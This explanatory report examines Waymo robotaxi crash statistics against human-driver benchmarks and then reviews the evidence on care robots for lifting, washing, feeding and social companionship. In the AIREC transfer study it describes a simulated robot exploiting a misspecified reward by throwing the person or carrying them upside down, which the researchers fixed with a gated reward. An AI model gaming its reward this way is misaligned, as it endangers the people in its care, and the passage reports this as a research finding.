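Companies have to report much more minor collisions to NHTSA than people report to the police. Until June 2025 they had to report any contact that damaged property, including scraping the underside of a car on the way into a parking lot. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares only crashes that both sets of records capture fairly well: those that injured someone, set off an airbag, or led the police to record a death or an incapacitating injury.

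These crashes count regardless of who caused them or who was hurt. The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*, an entry in an online catalogue of incidents, describes a crash in San Francisco in November 2023. The fleeing car hit a driverless Waymo that had entered the junction on green, then hit two people on the pavement and badly injured one of them. Waymo reported the severity to NHTSA as serious. Counting such crashes is fair because the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong.

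When Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the taxi, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that drove onto a freeway by mistake in October 2025 and stopped in the right-hand lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV steering round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The comparison leaves out this crash because nothing hit the taxi. Human drivers also cause crashes without being hit, but if driverless taxis stop in bad places more often than people do, the comparison makes them look safer than they are.

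Comparisons can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the right comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a taxi that crashes as often as the average car look nearly 80% worse.

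NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo multiplies its human benchmark for injury crashes by about 1.47 (1 ÷ 0.68). The national estimate may not be right for San Francisco or Phoenix, but even without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction to its benchmarks for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

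A fair comparison between driverless taxis and human drivers also has to cover similar roads. Waymo takes human crashes and mileage from the counties where its taxis run, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. For example, if people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, they average 3. If the taxis do three quarters of their driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 5. A taxi fleet with 4 crashes per million miles is then safer than human drivers on the same mix of roads, even though its crash rate is higher than the city average.

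Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust this weighting for time of day because public mileage figures are annual averages. The figures also don't show how the taxis perform in snow, which is rare in the five areas they cover.

Excluding freeways from both the human and the driverless data is fair, but the results then apply only to other roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind IIHS's 68% figure, found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. Waymo has few freeway miles for comparison, and the order that ended its freeway driving in California described that driving as an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the stoppage followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

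The taxis' mileage figures come from Waymo itself, because no federal rule requires companies to publish them. But Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to cancel out an 82% reduction in injury crashes. Its figures are at least consistent with each other. About 4 million miles and 500,000 rides a week work out to 8 miles per ride, including driving without passengers, which is plausible for a city taxi.

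### What Waymo's figures show

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference in injury crashes | Difference in serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −90% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −94% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | −100% |
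| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | −100% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −95% |

The taxis' own injury rates are fairly similar from city to city, but the human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. The 90% reduction in San Francisco is therefore mostly due to how often human drivers crash there. The 100% reduction in Atlanta is very weak evidence that the taxis are safer, because average drivers would have had only about two serious-injury crashes over the distance the taxis drove there, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

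The serious-injury figure for all five areas also depends on a small number of crashes. Waymo reports a 94.82% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies 3 crashes where about 58 were expected. The city percentages imply that one of the three was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

A count of 3 could come from a fleet whose long-run average is somewhat higher or lower. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing exactly k of them when the average is λ follows the Poisson distribution:

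P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

The 95% interval for the average number of crashes runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the average were 0.62, 3 or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.77, 3 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. These limits are 1% and 15% of the human benchmark of 58, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

The interval accounts for chance but not for possible errors in the count. Waymo includes a crash only if the police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury, and it marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Teoh and colleagues counted two driverless Waymo crashes with serious injuries by the end of 2024, and Waymo's taxis were involved in two fatal crashes in 2025, for a total of at least four. Waymo may have counted fewer because the police judged one of the injuries less severe or because a report is missing. If the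 true number were six, the reduction would still be about 90%.

Waymo's estimate of how many fewer serious-injury crashes its taxis have than average drivers has risen with mileage, from 92% fewer over the 170 million miles to December 2025 to 94% fewer over the 220 million miles to March 2026, the latter reported in Waymo (2026). Those figures are consistent with the taxis' total staying at three serious-injury crashes while they drove another 100 million miles, over which average drivers would have had about 21. That would be impressive, but police reports on some recent crashes may still be missing.

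Other serious crashes have happened since the June cut-off. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes one in Los Angeles in July, in which a car that had hit a pedestrian crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. In November, a speeding car hit a Waymo stopped at a junction in Phoenix, leaving the car's driver in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. If the police record both injuries as serious, both crashes will count against the taxis' safety record.

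### Why rear-end crashes have fallen least

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Knock-on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
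| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo's taxis have almost eliminated the crashes that a driver can prevent alone, such as collisions with lamp posts and crashes caused by running a red light, but they have made much less difference to crashes that depend on the driver behind. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the taxis' injury crashes.

Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's taxis ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on only 13 crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher.

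The same pattern appears in the accounts of individual crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag went off. Another vehicle hit the taxi from behind in 48 of them, including 24 in which the taxi was stopped at a stop sign or a red light. Understanding AI's earlier *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* covered 45 crashes. The taxi was stationary in 24 of them, and another vehicle rear-ended it in 7 more.

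Some of these taxis may have helped cause the collision by stopping unnecessarily. One braked for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and another started to move, then stopped again and put on its hazard lights for no stated reason. Drivers don't seem to hit Waymo's taxis from behind more often than they hit other cars, so the overall rate doesn't suggest that this is common. However, both reviews relied on Waymo's own descriptions, and a company is unlikely to volunteer that its car braked for no reason. Among the 78, Understanding AI found only one collision, with the girl in Santa Monica, in which a moving Waymo hit someone or something and was plausibly to blame.

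### The Insurance Institute's count

Teoh and colleagues, who work for IIHS, used a different method. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then discarded incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, those that were not really crashes, and two that were described in too little detail, which left 736.

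For each of the 736 crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on the side. They answered yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the rest. They kept 159 crashes, including the doubtful ones, and 64 of these involved Waymo taxis with no driver.

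Over about 50 million miles, the driverless taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The taxis' rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

The main weakness is that the result depends on judgement. Companies had filed 372 reports about driverless Waymos, and the researchers judged 64 of the crashes (17%) serious enough to count. About 203, more than half, would have had to count for the taxis to do no better than human drivers. The researchers were also cautious, because they included 39 crashes that were only "maybe" serious enough. Without those, the reduction would be 88%. Police involvement appears in the reports for 68% of the crashes they considered clearly serious enough and 16% of those they rejected, which suggests that they judged sensibly.

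The 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82% mainly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For crashes that injured someone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's. This agreement is reassuring because the methods are so different. Waymo counts every reported injury to anyone in a crash and raises the human benchmark to account for crashes not reported to police. IIHS does not adjust the human figures and instead excludes the taxis' trivial crashes. It found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for the taxis and 1.49 for human drivers. Both rates are less than half of Waymo's 0.67 and 3.77, but the ratio between taxi and human is nearly the same.

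San Francisco is the main exception. The taxis had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that the difference may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police. The study's rates support this. Human drivers around San Francisco and Phoenix had nearly the same rate of injury crashes, at 1.27 and 1.33 per million miles, but the Phoenix area had about three times San Francisco's rate of recorded crashes without a known injury. Arizona's lower reporting threshold, $300 of damage instead of $1,000, explains part of that gap, but Los Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco and about twice its rate of such crashes.

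If San Francisco's police record few minor crashes, human drivers there look safer than they are, which makes the taxis' advantage look smaller. Waymo (2025) said it dropped comparisons of police-reported crashes from its main page because such crashes are under-recorded in California, though it kept the comparisons in its downloads. The reason seems sound, although removing one of its less flattering measures from the page invites suspicion. By the study's figures for injury crashes alone, the taxis' crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than human drivers'.

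That is still less than the 90% that Waymo reports for injury crashes there, and the true figure is probably between the two. The estimates differ partly because IIHS used human crashes from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while the taxis stayed mostly in San Francisco itself, where streets are denser. Waymo's weighting by district is a better match in principle, but it makes the result depend more on the company's modelling.

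IIHS reports that the taxis' crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers', but that is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With one crash fewer, the rate would have been 48% lower than human drivers'. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. The taxis' rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than human drivers', based on three crashes. Waymo's larger and later record, with 9 cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected, is much better evidence about crashes with cyclists.

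### Empty taxis and drunk drivers

When a taxi is empty, a crash can injure fewer people. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Of the empty ones, 19% were in crashes that caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 45% of the occupied ones.

Counting injuries and unclear cases together, the taxis' crash rate was about 75% lower than human drivers'. By a rough calculation, it would have been about 66% lower if the empty taxis had been in such crashes as often as the occupied ones, so empty seats explain some of the advantage but not most of it. Waymo makes a similar point with airbags, which go off in its cars whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% less common for its taxis than for human drivers, the same reduction as for injury crashes.

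Driverless taxis add traffic when they drive without passengers. If a taxi drives two miles in total for every mile it carries a passenger, and its rate of injury crashes per mile is 18% of the human rate, the trip carries 36% of the risk of the passenger driving their own car. That is still a large reduction in risk, but there is none if the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus that was running anyway.

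The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, but Waymo's crash rates are still lower after a generous allowance for them. Suppose that impaired and distracted drivers cover a tenth of all miles but cause half of all injury crashes. The remaining drivers would then have half the crashes over nine tenths of the miles, or about 56% of the average rate. Compared with them, Waymo's reduction would be about 68% for injury crashes and 91% for serious ones. These shares are invented, and the comparison doesn't show how a careful driver would have behaved on a particular street. But the taxis are probably safer than many good drivers as well as the average driver.

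Insurance claims are another check on the result, because they don't depend on what people tell the police. They also reflect fault better than crash counts, since people usually claim against the driver they think is responsible. Waymo cites two studies of liability claims that it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Over the first 3.8 million miles, its taxis had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. Over 25 million miles, they had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

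The larger study also compared the taxis with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which are more likely to have automatic emergency braking. The reductions were almost the same, at 86% and 90%, so the advantage doesn't come simply from comparing new taxis with old cars. However, Waymo helped to produce these studies, and some of the people driving the newer cars were presumably drunk.

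### Deaths

In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, Texas injury lawyer Reyes (2026) counts three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos through the end of August 2026. No available account shows that a taxi caused a death, though Reyes cautions that early accounts are not final findings.

In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, a Waymo taxi was involved in a multi-vehicle collision that initial reports did not blame on it. In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the rear corner of a Waymo that had slowed to 8 mph to turn into a parking lot. Another vehicle then struck the rider. Police later sought a hit-and-run charge against a driver, but the charge doesn't explain why the motorcycle hit the taxi, so the way the taxi slowed still matters.

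An SUV hit a man crossing the road in Dallas on 7 August 2026 and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo taxi, according to the preliminary police account and CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo told NHTSA that its taxi had detected the man and slowed down before touching him at about 5 mph.

Three deaths are too few for a firm comparison, so Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate. Figures from Teoh and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Human drivers in the areas they studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving Waymo's 271 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's taxis had been in two by June. A fleet no safer than average would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the difference could be luck.

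If the Dallas crash counts as the third, the taxis would have to reach a total of about 400 million miles without a fourth for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. At their spring 2026 pace, they would reach that total in early 2027.

Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes that had occurred between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support the idea that sober, attentive driving prevents many deaths, but a simulation of old crashes cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

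### What is known about other companies

No other company publishes enough data to repeat these calculations. Between June 2025 and July 2026, companies reported to NHTSA 1,434 crashes involving automated driving systems, 1,200 of which involved Waymo vehicles. Waymo also appears to do most of the driverless driving in the United States, so its share of the crashes is very weak evidence about its relative safety.

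Tesla's robotaxis had been in 14 crashes in Austin by early 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The company at first redacted nearly all the details in its crash reports. In the spring it released descriptions of 17 crashes, which showed that most were not its system's fault and that many involved inattentive drivers hitting its cars from behind or from the side. Waymo's crashes follow a similar pattern, but Electrek points out that Tesla was running fewer than half of the 42 cars it had permits for in Texas. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can tell how good Tesla's record is, because 17 reported crashes would be poor over half a million miles but excellent over 20 million.

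Understanding AI found five injury crashes involving Zoox and two involving May Mobility between August 2025 and March 2026, some with a safety driver on board. In one May Mobility crash, in Atlanta, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel. This stopped the car from steering itself, and it hit a fire hydrant. These examples don't establish how often such problems occur.

Waymo's record isn't evidence about cars with other sensors and software, and the data on Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, are a reason not to assume that every company does as well. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to tell the police about, compared with 18% of Waymo's. That doesn't prove that Cruise crashed more often, since a company that reported fewer minor crashes would also have a higher share of serious ones.

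China's operators are even harder to assess. Baidu's Apollo Go said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, which would be enough for a useful comparison of injury crashes. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove the public's posts about crashes and other problems with driverless cars. A large failure still became public in April, when Apollo Go's taxis stopped across Wuhan and several crashes seem to have followed.

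Even for Waymo, IIHS had to read hundreds of reports by hand, which Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable as fleets grow. They want every company to report its miles by month and place and state whether a person was supervising the car. Researchers could then use NHTSA's crash records to calculate rates for Tesla and Zoox as readily as for Waymo.

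## How well care robots do their work

No care robot has a safety record like Waymo's. Researchers have published success rates for physical help such as lifting and feeding, but most of their tests used mannequins, simulations or a few volunteers, and the results show very little about injuries. Dozens of randomised trials have tested social robots, but they measured whether people felt or behaved better, not how often the robots failed.

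### Lifting and transfer

A robot that lifts a frail woman out of bed can hurt her without dropping her. Dragging can tear thin skin, a tight grip can bruise ribs, and a misplaced arm can leave her head unsupported. A human carer can feel her weight shift and hear her gasp, but a robot has to detect these signs with cameras and other sensors.

One of the most ambitious care robots is AIREC, a 150 kg humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo. Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025) describes how it put one hand on a man's knee and the other on his shoulder and rolled him onto his side, as carers do to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. This was a laboratory demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the movement works.

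In *Deep Predictive Learning with Proprioceptive and Visual Attention*, Miyake, Saito and colleagues (2024) used a mannequin to test how well a version of AIREC could help someone sit up in bed. The robot has two cameras and sensors in its arm joints that measure torque, or twisting force. The researchers first steered it through the movement nine times, sliding its left hand between the neck and the bed, steadying the legs with its right, then raising the upper body. A neural network learned from recordings of these movements to predict the next camera images and joint readings, and the robot moves its arms to the predicted positions. The researchers counted a reach as successful only if the torque at the wrist stayed below 1 newton metre, a sign that the hand had not pushed against the head or a shoulder.

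The robot raised the mannequin in all 30 attempts at bed heights used in its training and in 27 of 30 at new heights. An older network design without one of the new components failed all 60 times, and in at least one of those attempts the robot's hand hit the mannequin's head. By the rule of three, 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The mannequin was 1.8 metres tall but weighed only 8 kg, perhaps a tenth of the weight of a man that size, and it could not stiffen or pull away.

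A useful care robot would need to do more than one job. Idei, Miyake and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots*, trained a single network both to sit a mannequin up and to wipe its body with a towel. Learning to sit the mannequin up made the network's predictions for wiping slightly worse. They evaluated the network only in simulation.

In *Into My Arms* (November 2026), Miller, Almheiri and colleagues reported that AIREC had carried a mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair with no human help during the transfer, which they believe is a first for a humanoid. They trained the control software in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many movements and receives a numerical reward for good results. When the reward depended on the robot's hands reaching the person and on moving the person closer to the wheelchair,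 the simulated robot often threw the person. In one run it carried the person upside down by the ankles.

The researchers fixed this partly by making the reward for progress depend on holding the person close. They multiplied it by a number between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((d − 0.3) ÷ k))

Here d is the largest distance in metres between chosen points on the robot's hands and lower arms and matching points on the person's body, and k sets how abruptly the gate closes. While the robot holds the person, d is small and the gate stays near 1, so the robot gets almost the full reward for progress towards the wheelchair. If the robot throws the person, d grows and the gate falls towards 0, so the robot gets almost no reward for the distance the person travels. An engineer has to specify even that the robot shouldn't throw people, which a new care assistant would know without being told.

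On the real robot, the researchers replayed recorded movements, so AIREC could not adjust if the mannequin slipped. The same recording did not always produce the same result, and some runs failed. The mannequin weighed 15 kg. Holding a 50 kg person would require about 375 newton metres from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's can supply only 220, so the researchers could not measure how often it would fail when carrying an adult this way. Miller and colleagues expect stronger motors to solve the strength problem but consider safety more fundamental, because nothing guarantees that an ordinary neural network won't respond to a small change in the situation with a dangerous movement. They also want the robot to have a sense of touch over its whole body.

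Giulia De Togni, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, watched a humanoid robot lift a mannequin in a Tokyo laboratory. She writes in Asia Times that the engineers had repeated the test hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results. Elsewhere in her fieldwork, engineers cleared the floor and adjusted the lighting before demonstrations, and sometimes operated the robot partly or entirely by remote control.

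Japanese humanoid robots lifted real people between 2006 and 2015, but a carer had to do some of the work, such as lifting the legs. According to *CART-MPC* (2025), care providers do not actively use robots of this type, which are large and raise safety concerns.

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by having a simpler machine carry the person's weight. The humanoid in *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024) pushes and operates Fuji's Hug, the standing aid already on sale to care homes, which can support a person weighing up to 100 kg. The humanoid doesn't carry the person in its arms, so it can be about the size of a human carer, but it could still put the Hug in the wrong place.

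### Washing and feeding

A care robot can hurt someone even if it finishes washing them. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a simulated person with soft tissue and joints that give way when pushed, and adjusted it to match measurements from a real care mannequin. They had several control programs touch, push or scrub the forearm, upper arm or abdomen, with 140 attempts each.

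The best program completed 102 of its 140 attempts, or 72.9%. He and colleagues then checked whether it had touched the right part of the body and kept the force below 35 newtons on the arm or 21 on the abdomen. Of the 140 attempts, 79, or 56.4%, passed. In more than a fifth of the completed attempts, the robot would have scrubbed the wrong place or pressed too hard. The program observed the person only once, before it started, so it could not follow an arm that moved. A general-purpose robot model with no training for the task completed one attempt, which failed the same check.

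Robotic feeding arms are closer to everyday use. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe one from the University of Washington for people who cannot use their arms. It attaches to a wheelchair or a table. A camera on the robot shows the plate in a web app, the user picks a piece of food, and the robot spears it with a fork. The robot then locates the user's face and brings the fork to the mouth. A sensor on the fork stops the robot if the force near the face exceeds 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple.

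The team worked with a man who had quadriplegia to list likely problems when the robot feeds someone. The user may cough, get drawn into a conversation or take half a bite. The food may fall off, or the robot may stop too far from the mouth. He pointed out that users could deal with many of these problems themselves if they had enough control, so the app lets them pause the arm, send it back or try again.

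The University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) describes two studies of a robotic arm that helps people with motor impairments eat. In the first, six people each ate a meal with the arm in a cafeteria, office or conference room, and all of them managed to feed themselves. The arm picked up about 80% of the bites of main dishes it tried for, a rate that users in another study had considered just good enough. In the second, one of the six, Jonathan Ko, used the arm for ten meals at home. The standard settings worked less well in dim light and when he ate in bed, but he got round this by adjusting the system and taking more control.

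Missing one bite in five is tolerable because dropping a piece of broccoli wastes only a few seconds. Choking is far more serious, and the university gives no rate of injuries. The arm has fed people for a little over 15 hours in total, too little to measure how often someone would choke. The user must also be able to choose each bite, watch the fork and stop the arm. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to do any of these.

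*WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to let the robot estimate for itself when the person is ready for a bite. In an earlier round of tests, the robot stopped by accident when people opened their mouths as the fork approached. The researchers therefore had it complete the movement once the fork was within 5 cm of the mouth. Two people with motor impairments tried this version at home, eating six bites in a row. The change prevents the accidental stops, but the timing software can no longer hold back the fork if someone coughs or turns away at the last moment.

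Companies have sold feeding robots for about two decades but have discontinued most of them. Nanavati and colleagues suspect that the machines relied too much on fixed movements, which missed food, dropped it or made users strain their necks. Two that remain, Obi and Neater Eater, cost $8,625 and $6,500. The University of Washington's robotic arm costs about $50,000.

### Walking support and fetching

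A motorised walking frame typically senses how hard the user pushes on its handles, then helps uphill and brakes downhill. But a stumble also pushes the handles forward. If the frame speeds up as it would for a deliberate push, it rolls away just when the user needs something to hold.

The prototype in *A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications* (2025) helps people stand up by taking up to 61 kg off their legs. It can also lift a person's full weight, but the engineers tested this only with weight plates of up to 96 kg, to avoid endangering volunteers. Its failure rate when lifting people is therefore unknown, and tests with plates cannot show what happens when a person's knee gives way.

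Fetching is harder than it looks because the robot has to hand the object over in a way that the person can manage. It may let go too early, or offer a cup with the handle pointing the wrong way. *R2HandoverSim* (2026) compares four methods for controlling a robot arm that passes objects to a seated person. With 30 participants and 150 attempts per method, the best method succeeded 73.3% of the time and the worst 56.7%. At the best rate, someone who asked for eight things a day would have about two failed handovers a day. These failures matter much more with a cup of hot tea than with a television remote.

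Hello Robot's Stretch 4, the wheeled robot in Brian and Brenda Marquis's flat, uses cameras and sensors, both its own and others around the home, to work out where it is and who is in the room. It can also help read the small print on a prescription bottle. O'Brien gives no figures for how often it drops things, misses a reminder or fails to find Brian Marquis, so for now the evidence that it is useful comes from the couple's account and from demonstrations.

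Companies have also begun to sell humanoid robots for the home. In October 2025, 1X started taking orders for one called NEO at $20,000. Remote operators would help it with chores it had not learned. The launch announcement did not include rates of failures or falls.

*VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, attempted 50 hugs, handshakes and similar contacts with people. It succeeded in 31, including eight out of ten hugs and five out of ten handshakes. A handshake counted as a success if the robot's hand came within about 15 cm of the other person's. The robot is far from reliable enough to help someone out of a bath.

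### What the trials of social robots found

There is much better evidence on social robots. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, June 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 people in 17 countries. It covers only robots that interact socially, so it is not evidence about lifting or feeding. Fourteen trials involved older people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment, nine involved autistic children, and the rest involved children in hospital and other adults. Eleven trials used PARO, a furry robot seal that moves and makes noises when stroked.

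Kim and Jeon combined the results of 20 trials to estimate the effect on seven outcomes.

| Outcome | Trials | People | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 650 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 | Low |
| Quality of life | 5 | 472 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 | Very low |
| Depression | 7 | 620 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 | Very low |
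| Agitation | 4 | 484 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 | Very low |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 504 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 | Very low |
| Social and communication skills | 5 | 151 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 | −1.66 to 2.56 | Very low |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 461 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 | Very low |

The trials used different questionnaires, so Kim and Jeon converted their results to a common scale, an effect size called Hedges' g:

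g = J × (difference between the group averages ÷ standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. J corrects for small trials, and it reduces the result by only about 1% in a trial of 62 people, the typical size here. Suppose residents without a robot average 30 points on a symptom scale, residents with one average 25.6, and the standard deviation is 10. The effect size is then about 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, the average resident with a robot has milder symptoms than about 67% of those without one, compared with 50% if the robot had no effect.

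The 0.44 is the estimate for neuropsychiatric symptoms, which in dementia include agitation, anxiety, delusions and apathy. It is the only one of the seven effects that is statistically significant, meaning that its confidence interval excludes zero. The interval runs from 0.03, which would be too small to notice, to 0.84, which would be a large benefit.

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect across settings. A care home manager who is thinking of buying a robot needs to know what it would do in that particular home, which is what a prediction interval estimates. It is wider because it also allows for real differences between settings. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, the standard error of the average is about 0.157 and the variance of the true effect between settings is 0.088. With six trials the multiplier is 2.57, which gives:

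0.44 ± 2.57 × √(0.088 + 0.157²) = −0.42 to 1.30

The robot could therefore help residents in a new home a lot, make no difference or make them somewhat worse. By the same calculation, the chance that it would not help them at all is roughly one in eight. The prediction intervals for the other six outcomes also include zero.

Certainty grades come from a system called GRADE. Randomised trials start at "high" and lose a level for each serious weakness, such as bias, conflicting results or too little data. Kim and Jeon took off two levels for neuropsychiatric symptoms, one because participants and staff know whether they have a robot, and one because the trials differed so much. The other outcomes lost at least three levels.

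Kim and Jeon also recalculated the one significant result six times, leaving out a different trial each time. It lost significance in five of the six, with p-values between 0.051 and 0.095 (significance requires less than 0.05). This check is rather harsh, because a barely significant result will often lose significance when there is less data. With p-values in that range, the check suggests that the evidence is thin rather than that the effect is zero.

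One of the six trials, by Petersen and colleagues, reports its results inconsistently. Its table shows that anxiety and depression scores changed more in the PARO group. According to the abstract, the scores increased, but according to the conclusion, stress and anxiety decreased. Kim and Jeon treated the change as an improvement. Without this trial, the effect would be 0.40 and no longer significant. If the scores really rose, the trial would be evidence against the robot.

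The result for agitation adds little independent support, because three of the four trials behind it contributed the same agitation or anxiety scores to the estimate for neuropsychiatric symptoms. The stress and pain estimate combines children having needles inserted with older people in long-term distress, and the social skills estimate comes entirely from autistic children, so neither is strong evidence about care for older people.

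### Why the control group needs a toy seal

A resident who spends 15 minutes with PARO gets a visit from a staff member, something soft to hold, and a machine that responds to touch. If she is calmer afterwards than a resident who got none of these, any of the three could be the reason.

In an Australian trial of 415 people with dementia, published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues separated the effect of the electronics in PARO, a robotic seal, from the effect of the seal itself. Some residents used a working PARO, some used the same seal with its robotic functions disabled, and some had their usual care. If, for example, agitation fell by 4 points with the working seal, 3 with the disabled one and none with usual care, the electronics would account for only 1 point of the reduction. Researchers who compared only the working seal with usual care would credit the robot with all 4.

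On video recordings, residents with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care, but a standard questionnaire showed no difference in agitation. Compared with the disabled seal, the working one was better only at engaging residents, who looked at it and talked to it more. The extra engagement may be worth having, but PARO costs far more than a soft toy. Its price in Japan in 2018 was 400,000 yen (about $3,800), according to the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018).

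Kim and Jeon combined six trials that measured neuropsychiatric symptoms. The largest benefit, an effect size of 1.05 over four months in care homes, came from Joy for All robot pets, which are simple battery-powered toys. If that result holds up, the benefit of a care robot may not depend mainly on sophisticated electronics.

### What happens in ordinary use

Researchers usually give a robot a fixed schedule and someone to run the sessions, but a care home has to fit the robot into a working day. The Evangelische Heimstiftung, a large German non-profit care provider, has been trying to do this since late 2023 with Navel, a 72 cm talking robot with large, expressive eyes. Navel addresses residents by name, remembers parts of earlier conversations, tells jokes and recites poems.

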